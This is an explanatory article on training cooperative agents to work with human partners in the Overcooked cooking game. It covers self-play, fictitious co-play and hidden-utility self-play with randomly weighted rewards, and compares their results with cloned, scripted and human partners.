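# Modelling human partners as biased or differently motivated agents

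## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail human partners

In research on cooperative AI, a model of a human partner is a simulated person with whom an agent practises a shared task before working with a real one. Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to a higher numerical reward. Researchers use simulated partners because a single training run takes millions of steps, far more than volunteers could complete. Every simulation makes assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make. If those assumptions are wrong, an agent can score very well in training and then get in the way when it works with a real person.

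The usual test bed is a cooking game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, stripped the commercial video game Overcooked down to two cooks on a small grid. At each step a cook moves up, down, left or right, stands still, or interacts with the square in front. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 timesteps; a cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving counter, and both players receive 20 points. Five kitchens have become standard:

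- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts one cook near the onions and the other near the serving counter.
- Coordination Ring makes both cooks travel round a loop.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards a trick that few players see at first, which is to pass onions across the middle counter and save the walk around it.

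### One score for two players

Overcooked is a common-payoff game: all players receive the same reward, so none gains at another's expense. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Two policies together have an expected return,

J(agent, partner) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the shared rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count a little less. The best response to a given partner is the policy that makes J as large as possible with that partner.

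In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself, or with a partner that learns alongside it. Self-play produced champion programs for Go and StarCraft, which are competitive games. Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to show why the competition matters. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points. The human then makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes its partner will play well and picks the branch that can lead to 8 points. The human again makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst possible result. In the forum post *human ai collaboration*, one of the co-authors generalises that self-play in a competitive game moves towards a policy that guarantees some minimum against any opponent, but provides no such guarantee with a partner in a cooperative game.

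Cooperative games also tend to have several equally good solutions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein et al., 2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid a collision and can swerve left or right. Either works if both robots follow the same rule. Such a rule is a convention, and self-play settles on one more or less by accident.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with a very small game. A red agent and a blue agent have one green square above them and one below, and they earn points only when they stand on different green squares. In one training run, red may learn to go up and blue to go down, while in another they learn the reverse. If red from the first run is paired with blue from the second, both go up to the same square. Training doesn't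 correct this, because once a pair has a convention that works, neither agent gains by trying something else alone.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named the resulting problem zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. It means cooperating with a new partner without further training, as an agent must when a person joins it in the kitchen for the first time.

### What happened with people

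Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people at play, about 16 games per kitchen, and used behaviour cloning to turn the recordings into simulated humans. In behaviour cloning, a neural network learns by supervised learning to predict the recorded person's action from the state of the game. The researchers cloned one model from half of the data to train with, and cloned a "proxy human" from the other half to keep back for testing. The clones were crude and sometimes froze, so the researchers added a rule that forced a random action after three steps in the same spot. Most clones, when paired with themselves, scored about as well as an average person in three kitchens, but a good deal worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

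The experiment then compared several agents over games of 400 timesteps. One had trained in self-play, and another came from population-based training, in which three agents train with one another and the worst is repeatedly replaced with a modified copy of the best. A third had learned a best response to the first clone. The self-play and population agents scored extremely well with partners of their own kind. With the proxy human, their scores fell so far that they struggled to match the clone, which only imitates, and the agent that had trained with the clone beat them both.

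Part of that fall in score occurs because the proxy human is a weaker cook than a fully trained agent, which has nothing to do with coordination. To allow for this, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy human and used its score as a ceiling. The ceiling was below the self-play agents' scores when paired with themselves but well above their scores with the proxy, so a large loss remains even after accounting for the partner's weakness.

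Using a human model is not always better than using none, though. Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that plan ahead by search. A planner given the exact proxy model did well. One given the other clone, which was fitted to different games by the same sort of players, often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The loops were hard to escape because both the planner and its partner chose their actions without any randomness in that test, but the result still suggests that relying on one precise model of a person can be risky.

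Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person playing with only one type of agent. The clone-trained agent did better than both other agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Agent type had a significant effect on score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the clone-trained agent scored higher than the agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01). These figures exclude games in which participants mostly watched the agent or obstructed it. Including those games raises the p-value for the comparison with self-play to .06.

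The effect was weaker with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues plausibly guess that this is because people adjust to their partner. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person stood in the way. People learned to stand elsewhere, which the proxy human could not learn to do. Other habits were harder to work around. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and would wait beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually allowed for movement in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

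### Conventions or unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the benefit of training with a clone might come from variety rather than from the clone's resemblance to a human. A clone plays more erratically than a trained agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters more of the game. They thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent through self-play on arbitrary kitchens and seeing whether the problem shrinks.

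Later work is more favourable to the rival explanation. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents per kitchen and paired each with the others, a test called cross-play. They then repeated the training, changing only the starting positions of practice games, which now came from games between different agents. Each agent still trained only with itself. The table gives average points per game.

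| Kitchen | With itself | With another agent | With another agent, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In two kitchens, agents have no trouble working with other agents. In the other three, much of the loss disappears when agents train from more varied starting positions, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failure in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. That seems right for Forced Coordination, where the gap between own-partner and other-partner scores falls from 61 points to 8. It is less clear for Coordination Ring, where varied starts also raised the agents' scores with themselves, to 269, so the gap only fell from 118 points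 to 71.

Jha and colleagues came close to running the test that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained an agent by self-play on kitchens from a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ layouts, then had 80 people play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, neither of which had appeared in training. With people, the agent scored higher than agents trained by fictitious co-play (described below), even though those agents had trained in the test kitchens. It scored lower than agents trained by E3T, a self-play method that adds random moves to the partner during training, but participants rated Jha and colleagues' agent the most adaptive and least frustrating partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied kitchens with varied partners and reports higher scores than earlier methods when the partner is a human proxy.

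So the failure comes more from training by self-play in a single kitchen than from self-play itself. But in every generated kitchen, both players earned points only for delivering soup, so the added variety did not include players with different goals.

### Training with a pool of partners

Another remedy keeps the kitchen fixed and varies the partner. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-stage method called fictitious co-play.

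In the first stage, Strouse and colleagues built a pool of partners by training 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random starting point so that they could settle on different conventions. They saved three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that had reached half of its final reward, and the finished one. The early versions stand in for unskilled partners and require no extra training. In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn at random from these 96 policies. The partners no longer learn, so only the new agent adapts. It has a memory, so its actions can depend on what the partner has done so far in the game.

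The method depended on including early versions of the agents in the training pool. With a proxy human, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, against 4.7 when the pool held only finished agents. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mix of agents. Teams of a person and a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent (p < .001), and participants preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others (p < .05). One of those other agents had trained with a behaviour-cloned human. The clone was fitted to only half of five recorded games per kitchen, so an agent trained with a clone based on better human data might still win. The clone-trained agent again beat plain self-play (p < .001), which supports the finding of Carroll and colleagues more strongly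 than their own user study did.

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEP, a method that adds variety to the pool by giving each partner a bonus, on top of the task reward, for actions that the pool as a whole seldom takes.

Recent work still trains agents this way. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains its agent with 16 self-play partners, uses a similar bonus to make their styles differ, and takes weaker partners from earlier stages of training. In a study with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, and attributed the difference to the participants' uneven experience with the game.

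### What a task-reward pool assumes about people

All these methods aim at the same quantity. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write it as the average of J(agent, human) over a distribution of human policies, P_H:

choose the agent's policy to maximise E[J(agent, human)], with the human drawn from P_H.

P_H gives how often the agent would meet each possible way of playing. Nobody knows P_H, so a researcher has to substitute another distribution, and every assumption about people enters through that substitute. Self-play puts all the probability on a copy of the agent. Training with a clone puts it all on one imitation of a few recorded players, which is also narrow. Fictitious co-play spreads it evenly over its pool of training partners.

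Every partner in that pool came from the same training procedure, which increases J under the task reward, the score that the game awards. Partners vary only in their random starting point, which affects which good solution they reach, and in when they were saved, which affects how far their training has progressed. The pool therefore represents people who all want the game's points and differ only in convention and skill. MEP is a slight exception, since a bonus leads its partners to give up some points for unusual actions, but the bonus does not direct them towards any goal that a person might have.

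Yu and colleagues show the consequence in a kitchen where players can make onion or tomato soup. The tomatoes are far away, so tomato soup takes extra steps, and every partner in the fictitious co-play pool learned to cook only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions will still fetch tomatoes. The trained agent kept adding onions anyway, which produced mixed soups that were worth nothing.

A partner can fall outside the training pool without having unusual preferences. *PopGen* (2026) tests agents with scripted partners who do only part of the job. With partners who plated and served soup but never fetched an onion, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot, so there was nothing to serve. Agents trained with fictitious co-play and MEP also kept to plating, and did little when the partner was already doing that. *PopGen*'s proposed agent put in about five onions per game with the same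 partners.

Strouse and colleagues had already conceded that their method may well produce poor partners where the task reward fits badly with how people approach a task, and that the same would hold for any method without human data. Yu and colleagues disagree with the second claim. Their method, hidden-utility self-play, fills the pool with partners that pursue randomly drawn rewards.

Having different goals is only one way a person can depart from the pool's assumption. Suppose a cook carries an onion past the nearest pot to one further away. She may prefer the far pot and be competently pursuing a reward of her own. She may have slipped and will use the near pot next time. She may have a habit that adds steps in every game and that she wouldn't defend, which is a persistent error. She may have looked only a step or two ahead and missed that the longer walk delays the next soup, or she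 may wrongly believe that the near pot is full. Or she may have noticed that the agent always uses the near pot and be keeping out of its way. This last case is a problem for the objective itself, because P_H is then not fixed but depends on the agent she is paired with.

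## Giving the simulated human a hidden reward

Yu and colleagues use the kitchen with the faraway tomatoes, which they call Distant Tomato, to motivate hidden-utility self-play (HSP). Cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, and either soup earns 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in 10 timesteps and onion soup in 20, but walking to the tomatoes takes more time than the faster cooking saves. Mixed soups earn nothing, so cooks who want different soups can't compromise by combining ingredients.

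Every partner in an ordinary pool cooks onions here, so the agent never learns that an onion can be the wrong thing to add. More self-play partners wouldn't help, because they would all be trying to earn the same points.

Like fictitious co-play, HSP first builds a pool of partners and then trains an agent with them, but it gives half of the partners a different reward.

### A game with two rewards

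Yu and colleagues describe each biased partner as one player in a hidden-utility Markov game, ⟨S, A, P, R_w, R_t⟩. S is the set of kitchen states, A is each player's set of actions, and P gives the probability of each next state after both players act. R_t is the task reward, and R_w is a hidden reward that only the simulated human sees. Training adjusts the agent's policy, π_a, to maximize R_t and the simulated human's policy, π_w, to maximize R_w.

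Write J(π_a, π_w | R) for the expected return when the two play together and R keeps the score. A solution is a pair of policies, π_a* and π_w*, such that

J(π_a*, π_w* | R_t) ≥ J(π_a, π_w* | R_t) for every alternative π_a, and

J(π_a*, π_w* | R_w) ≥ J(π_a*, π_w | R_w) for every alternative π_w.

Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could increase its own reward by changing only its own policy. If R_w is the same as R_t, the players have the same goal and the method reduces to ordinary self-play.

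Suppose the simulated human gains from cooking tomatoes and loses from cooking onions. The agent would earn 20 points from either soup. Once its partner has started on tomatoes, adding an onion would make the soup worthless, so the agent does best to bring another tomato or fetch a dish. The partner then has no reason to switch to onions. Tomato soup can therefore be an equilibrium, even though onion soup would be the better choice if both players wanted points.

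Hiding the reward matters less in this first stage, because each pair trains under one fixed R_w and the agent can adapt to its partner over millions of steps without seeing the reward. The hidden reward becomes a difficulty in the second stage, when a new agent meets many partners and can judge each one only by its behaviour.

The overall objective follows from the one for ordinary pools. Instead of a distribution over human policies, P_H, the researcher chooses a distribution over hidden rewards, P_R, and trains the final agent π_A to

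maximise E[J(π_A, π̃_w(R_w) | R_t)], with R_w drawn from P_R,

where π̃_w(R_w) is the simulated human's policy in an equilibrium for that reward. The final agent still works for the task reward, so it helps with tomato soup only because that is how to score with such a partner. Yu and colleagues prove that a suitable hidden reward can produce any human policy that doesn't adapt to the agent, but the proof allows rewards of any shape, and the method uses a much smaller family.

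### Rewards built from game events

A reward function could give a separate number to every combination of state and actions, which is far too many to search. HSP uses weighted sums of game events instead:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = φ(s, a₁, a₂) · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_m w_m.

Here φ records which of m chosen events happen when the players take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, and w holds one weight for each event. A positive weight makes the simulated human seek the event, a negative weight makes it avoid the event, and a zero weight leaves it indifferent.

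Most events are physical, such as taking an onion from the dispenser or lifting a finished soup from the pot with a dish. A few depend on which soups a pot can still produce. Placing an ingredient is "viable" if the pot can still produce a soup that earns points. It is "optimal" if it doesn't lower the best reward the pot could reach, and "catastrophic" if it lowers that reward from a positive value to zero. The order reward is the game's own reward for a soup, and the simulated human receives either all of it or none.

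For each new partner, Yu and colleagues draw every weight at random from a short set, with each value equally likely. The sets differ by kitchen. The onion-only kitchens are Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Many Orders is a second tomato kitchen, with three pots and an extra recipe of one onion and two tomatoes.

| Event | Onion-only kitchens | Distant Tomato | Many Orders |
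|---|---|---|---|
| Take an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 | −5, 0, 5 | −5, 0, 5 |
| Take a tomato from the dispenser | – | 0, 10, 20 | 0, 10, 20 |
| Take a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 5 |
| Pick up a soup | −10, 0, 10 | −5, 0, 5 | −5, 0, 5 |
| Put an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | −10, 0, 10 | −3, 0, 3 |
| Put a tomato in a pot | – | −10, 0, 10 | −3, 0, 3 |
| Viable placement | – | −10, 0, 10 | −10, 0, 10 |
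| Optimal placement | – | −10, 0, 10 | −10, 0 |
| Catastrophic placement | – | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Deliver a soup | −10, 0 | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |
| Order reward (multiplier) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In one possible draw for Distant Tomato, putting a tomato in a pot has weight +10, putting an onion in a pot has weight −10, the order reward of 20 has weight 1, and every other weight is zero. If the partner places all three ingredients, a delivered tomato soup is worth 3 × 10 + 20 = 50 to it. A delivered onion soup is worth 3 × (−10) + 20 = −10, so the partner does better by standing idle than by cooking onions. Under the task reward, both soups are worth 20.

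If the order reward is set to zero and nothing else changes, the tomato soup is still worth 30, but the partner collects all of it by filling the pot and gains nothing when anyone serves the soup. The partner can't add more tomatoes until the pot is emptied, so it depends on a companion to serve. An agent that trains with this partner gets practice at serving soup for someone who is rewarded only for cooking it.

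The sets of weights reflect some of the researchers' judgements. In both tomato kitchens, a partner can gain up to 20 for taking a tomato and is never penalised for it, but can be penalised for taking an onion. This difference may be needed to make a long walk worthwhile, but it means the researchers had already decided that tomatoes were a likely preference before they tested the agent with tomato-loving partners.

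Some draws also seem unlikely to describe a real person. The weight on a catastrophic placement is either 0 or +10, and the order reward is ignored half of the time. In one draw out of four, a partner in a tomato kitchen gets a bonus for ruining a soup and loses nothing by missing the order reward. A pool can include a few such partners without much harm, but the random draw doesn't limit how many there are.

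### Making the pool

The first stage starts with 36 draws of w. The onion-only sets allow 216 combinations, so 36 draws cover at most a sixth of them. Distant Tomato allows 34,992, of which they cover about one in a thousand. Many of those combinations would lead to the same behaviour, though. For example, doubling the reward for taking tomatoes makes no difference to a partner who already takes as many as it can.

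For each draw, the researchers train two policies together, a biased partner on R_w and a companion on R_t. They use MAPPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for multiplayer games, and stop at an approximate equilibrium. The biased partner goes into the candidate pool, and the companion is needed only for the next step, which measures how the partner behaves.

That measurement counts events. For partner i and event k, let EC_k(i) be the expected number of times the event happens in a game between the partner and its companion. The diversity of a set of partners S is

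ED(S) = Σ_{i,j∈S} Σ_k c_k · |EC_k(i) − EC_k(j)|, with c_k = 1 / max_i EC_k(i).

The constant c_k puts all events on a common scale. Without it, events that happen many times per soup would outweigh events that happen once. Suppose partner A places 30 onions and delivers 10 soups per game, partner B places 27 and delivers 10, and partner C places none and delivers 5. If 30 and 10 are the largest counts in the pool, A and B differ by 3/30 + 0 = 0.1, while A and C differ by 30/30 + 5/10 = 1.5.

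Checking every possible subset of partners would take too long, so Yu and colleagues choose greedily. They start with a random partner, then keep adding whichever remaining partner raises ED the most until they have 18. In the small example, if they started with A, they would add C next and might never add B.

This filter removes duplicates, which slow training and, in the researchers' comparison, lowered scores in two of three kitchens. But it compares only totals, so it treats two partners who place the same number of onions as identical even if one works steadily and the other in bursts. And since it selects for the largest differences, it probably favours stranger draws over more ordinary ones.

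The other half of the pool is trained to score points. Yu and colleagues take six policies trained with MEP, which gives partners a bonus for unusual actions, and save each at the beginning, middle and end of training. This adds 18 partners, for a total of 36. Yu and colleagues report that including this half improves results in practice. It also adds variety in conventions, which the biased half covers poorly because HSP trains only one pair for each hidden reward. A partner that prefers tomatoes, for example, appears in the pool only with the convention that its training run settled on.

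### Training the agent

In the second stage, the final agent plays with partners drawn uniformly from the 36, and only the agent learns.

| | Biased partners | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plays with | one companion | a random member of the pool |
| Memory | none | recurrent layer |
| Training steps | 10 million | 100 million |
| Games in parallel | 100 | 300 |

The step counts come from the paper's appendix, but its main text gives 100 million steps for every policy. Both stages use games of 400 timesteps, a learning rate of 0.0005 and a discount factor γ of 0.99. All networks begin with three convolutional layers, which process the kitchen as a grid, and output a probability for each of the six actions. The final agent also has a gated recurrent unit, a layer that carries information from one timestep to the next.

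The agent needs that layer because the current state often doesn't reveal what the partner wants. If the partner is carrying a tomato, or the pot already has two in it, the agent can tell by looking. But between soups, when the pot is empty and both cooks' hands are free, a tomato-lover and an onion-lover can look exactly alike, and the agent has to decide what to fetch. Without memory, a policy must make the same choice with both partners, but with memory it can use the earlier soups to decide.

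Remembering a partner's past choices can quickly reveal what the partner prefers. Say half of the partners choose tomatoes for nine soups in ten, and the other half do so for one soup in ten. Before the first soup, the chance that the partner is a tomato-lover is 0.5. After one tomato soup it is 0.9, and after two it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. HSP doesn't compute these probabilities. It relies on reinforcement learning to find a use for the memory, which may or may not work well. The released code for MEP used a final agent without memory, and Yu and colleagues found that adding memory helped MEP too.

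During training, MAPPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come, and adjusts the policy when play turns out better or worse than the estimate. In HSP, the critic also receives a label that identifies the current partner. How much a position is worth depends heavily on the partner, so the label makes the estimates more accurate. The agent never sees the label, and the critic is not used after training.

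The varied partners make training noisy. Yu and colleagues found that training became unstable and broke down in three kitchens when they ran only 50 or 100 games in parallel, so they use 300.

The final agent trains on points for soups plus small extra rewards for useful steps towards delivering one. All the methods in the comparison use this technique, called reward shaping. Without it, an untrained agent might almost never deliver a soup and so have nothing to learn from. In the onion-only kitchens, the agent gets 3 points for an optimal placement, 3 for taking a dish and 5 for picking up a finished soup. These bonuses shrink to zero by the end of training. The biased partners get none, which makes sense because giving them all the same bonuses would pull them back towards the same routine.

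Distant Tomato is an exception. There the agent also gets 10 for fetching a tomato when a pot holds only tomatoes and still has room, and the partner isn't already carrying one. It gets 5 for an optimal tomato placement and loses 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These amounts shrink only to half. In effect, the shaping rewards the agent for finishing tomato soups its partner started and penalises it for starting its own, which is close to the behaviour the kitchen is meant to test. The other methods had the same shaping and still failed with tomato-loving partners, so the shaping alone can't explain HSP's success. But an agent has few chances to earn the bonus if nobody in its pool starts a tomato soup. The result in this kitchen therefore seems to come from the biased partners and the shaping together.

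### What the method costs

Yu and colleagues name two main limitations. One is that somebody who knows the game has to write the list of events, so the method can produce only preferences that the list can express. For example, the list has an event for putting an onion in a pot but doesn't distinguish one pot from another, so no choice of weights will produce a cook who carries an onion past the nearest pot because she prefers the far one. A researcher could add an event for each pot, but would have to think of that preference first. Yu and colleagues suggest learning the rewards instead of designing them.

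The other limitation is computation. The fictitious co-play and MEP agents in the same comparison each needed 12 first-stage policies, saved at three points in training to make a pool of 36. HSP needed 36 biased pairs, half of which it discarded, and six MEP policies. Its pool therefore took at least 42 training runs to reach the same size, and each new kitchen needs a new pool. Yu and colleagues propose reusing parts of trained policies, or estimating from human data which rewards are likely. HSP could then draw likely rewards more often instead of sampling uniformly, so fewer runs would go to partners unlike any real person.

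### Later work with random rewards

Other researchers soon reused the hidden-reward game, at first to make partners for testing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, train what they call behaviour-preferring agents on

r_w = r + φ · w,

where r is the game's own reward. As in HSP, one player receives r_w and the others receive only r. But the game's reward is now always present, which Wang and colleagues say is there to stop the partners from sabotaging the task. They also cap the number of events that can have a non-zero weight, to rule out unusual behaviour. Both changes deal with the unlikely people in HSP's draws. The price is that they also rule out a person who is simply not interested in the score.

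Wang and colleagues also select partners differently, because two partners who behave very differently can still call for the same response. A partner who only fetches dishes and a partner who only delivers soup both need someone to fill the pots. The two would count as very different under HSP's filter, but an agent that has trained with one learns little from the other. So Wang and colleagues count the events in the play of each partner's best response. They arrange the similarities between these counts in a matrix K and look for the subset of partners whose submatrix of K has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if two best responses have the same counts, and grows as the responses become more distinct. This seems a better criterion for training as well, since the agent has to learn the response.

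The new method still requires choosing events by hand. Wang and colleagues admit that this takes a thorough understanding of the task and that a complete list is hard to produce. But they showed that the approach works outside the kitchen by building test partners for a simulated football game in which the agent has several teammates.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) adopts their recipe for a version of Overcooked in which players can't see everything, and scales the order reward by either 0.1 or 1. At 0.1, a partner is nearly indifferent to the score, a compromise between HSP's zero and the full reward in *ZSC-Eval*.

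A small number of randomly drawn weights can easily bunch together. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) compared four ways to choose ten sets of weights for six features, with each weight between 0 and 10. The first was plain random choice. The second, stratified sampling, divides each weight's range into ten equal parts and takes one value from each, so that no part is missed. In the other two, a small neural network or a language model proposed weights based on earlier results. When the agents played with partners trained on other random weights, stratified sampling beat random choice in all three kitchens, for example by 131.4 to 85.6. Stratified sampling would presumably also improve HSP's 36 draws from nearly 35,000 combinations.

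Powell and colleagues also say that HSP does nothing to enforce diversity, which overlooks its greedy filter. HSP scored far lower than their own methods, but those methods train a separate agent for each set of weights and let the ten agents vote on every action. In the kitchen just mentioned, voting alone raised their unmodified baseline from 20.6 to 67.4, while HSP, which uses a single agent, scored 26.8. The comparison is better evidence for voting than against hidden rewards. Their partners also represent a narrower group than people with biases. The weights are never negative, so no partner dislikes anything, and their example is self-driving cars whose makers weigh speed and safety differently.

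The most recent work focuses on using the pool of partners rather than making it. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that a single agent trained with a varied pool tends to settle on one compromise that works passably with everyone. They train ten pairs of partners with random rewards, group those that play well with one another, and train a specialist for each group. In one large kitchen, this gave three groups. During a game, neural networks predict what the new partner will do next, such as pick up an onion, and the system chooses the specialist whose group best fits those predictions. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for working out what others intend. HSP leaves this process to the agent's memory, while this method carries it out in separate, visible steps.

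The random rewards in that study are much weaker than HSP's. Ni and colleagues draw a weight for each of six events from a normal distribution, with a typical size of 0.15 for frequent events, such as putting an onion in a pot, and 0.5 for rarer ones, such as delivering a soup. They add these rewards to the task reward, and each player in a pair gets its own weights. At those sizes, the random rewards for the three onions, the plate, the finished soup and the delivery add up to about 2 points, while the task reward for the soup is 20. So these partners probably all try to make soup and differ mainly in how they make it. A dislike as strong as the tomato-lover's, at −10 per onion, is well outside the range of these weights.

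Training now takes less compute. Ni and colleagues report that training the ten pairs for one kitchen takes about two hours on a graphics processor, and each specialist takes another one to two hours. Their system matched or beat a single best-response agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen.

However, the partners in those tests came from the same random-reward procedure as the training pool, only with new weights. Wang and colleagues had already warned that training and test partners made by the same method tend to be alike. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) partly addresses this concern. It tests with 12 held-out partners whose rewards favour particular chores, such as boiling rice or washing dishes, and compares agents trained with fictitious co-play, MEP or behaviour-preferring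 pools. An agent that does well with unfamiliar weights has learned to handle new mixtures of events that the designers had already listed, but a human partner may have motives that the list leaves out.

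## Tests of hidden-reward training with models, scripts and people

Yu and colleagues tested HSP with behaviour-cloned human models, scripted partners and people. They compared it with fictitious co-play, MEP and TrajDiv, which pushes the partners in a pool towards different sequences of moves. The results with clones and scripts are averages over five training runs.

### Behaviour-cloned partners

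The clones came from Carroll and colleagues, who had recorded people only in onion kitchens, so this test leaves out Distant Tomato and Many Orders. The table gives average points per game. The two numbers in each cell are for the agent's two possible starting positions.

| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published result | 141.1 / 84.6 | 92.7 / 107.3 | 54.5 / 55.8 |
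| Fictitious co-play | 282.8 / 203.8 | 161.3 / 161.0 | 95.9 / 92.7 |
| MEP | 291.7 / 203.4 | 161.8 / 164.2 | 108.8 / 111.1 |
| TrajDiv | 289.3 / 194.2 | 150.8 / 142.1 | 60.1 / 53.7 |
| HSP | 300.3 / 217.1 | 160.0 / 160.6 | 107.4 / 106.6 |

HSP leads by 9 and 13 points in the two positions of Asymmetric Advantages, and MEP does as well or slightly better in the other two kitchens. Even HSP's lead in Asymmetric Advantages is sensitive to how MEP is trained. MEP scored 298.2 in the first position when Yu and colleagues doubled its pool to 72 partners, and 218.8 in the second when they used its original sampling rule, which gives the agent more practice with weak partners. Neither change closed the gap in both positions, but HSP's lead is about as large as the effect of changing an ordinary training setting. Implementation quality mattered far more, since the new version of fictitious co-play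 scored twice the best published result in the first position.

Yu and colleagues argue that the gain is small because clones are a poor test. They measured the share of the onions each player put in the pots and the share of the soups each player delivered, both in recorded games by people and in games by the clones. The clones' games covered only part of the range of the people's games.

One would expect this when a single network imitates many people. If half of the recorded players do nearly all the cooking and the other half do nearly all the delivering, a clone without memory is trained on both choices in the same situations and learns to mix them. It then does about half of each job and resembles none of the players. An agent that can't work with a specialist would not be at a disadvantage with such a partner. A tie between two agents in this test is therefore weak evidence that they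 would do equally well with people.

### What the biased and ordinary partners contribute

Yu and colleagues also used the clones to test two design choices for HSP's pool, filtering the biased partners and adding MEP partners. The scores below are averages over the two starting positions.

| Pool | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 filtered biased partners and 18 MEP partners (HSP) | 258.7 | 160.3 | 107.0 |
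| 36 unfiltered biased partners | 264.1 | 157.6 | 97.2 |
| 36 unfiltered biased partners and 18 MEP partners | 260.3 | 138.9 | 84.4 |

They conclude that filtering helps and recommend including a few MEP partners. The case for filtering is reasonable, since the last pool differs from HSP's only in keeping all the biased partners, and it did much worse in two kitchens. The case for MEP partners is weaker. The pool without them was also unfiltered, so it differs from HSP's in two ways. The two unfiltered pools differ only in the MEP partners, and the pool that included them scored lower in every kitchen, perhaps because a pool of 54 needs longer training. The experiment didn't include a pool of filtered biased partners alone, which would have helped to show whether adding MEP partners is useful.

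### Scripted partners

A script is a set of hand-written rules, so it can follow a preference much more stubbornly than a clone. The "placement" scripts keep putting onions or tomatoes in pots and never serve. The "placement and delivery" scripts spend half of their time trying to deliver soup. The "everywhere" scripts keep leaving onions or dishes on the counters. A script that can't do its favourite thing, for instance because all the pots are full, walks to a random empty square. These are some of the average scores:

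| Kitchen and script | Fictitious co-play | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato, tomato placement | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato, tomato placement and delivery | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders, tomato placement and delivery | 329.1 | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, onion placement | 334.8 | 330.5 | 323.6 | 376.8 |
| Coordination Ring, onions everywhere | 109.1 | 124.0 | 116.9 | 121.2 |
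| Counter Circuit, dishes everywhere | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |

With the tomato-placer in Distant Tomato, the HSP agent delivered about 14 soups per game and the other agents about one. The script did all the cooking, so an agent could score well just by fetching dishes and serving. The other agents had only learned to make onion soup, and a single onion would ruin the script's tomato soup. HSP's advantage was much smaller when the script also delivered, and it disappeared with the delivering script in Many Orders and with the onion-scatterer in Coordination Ring.

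Yu and colleagues designed HSP and also wrote these scripts, so they knew what kinds of partner its pool would contain. To show that the test was fair, they measured how far each script's event counts were from those of its nearest neighbour among the scripts and biased partners. The average distance was larger for scripts than for biased partners in every kitchen, for example 1.90 against 0.70 in Distant Tomato.

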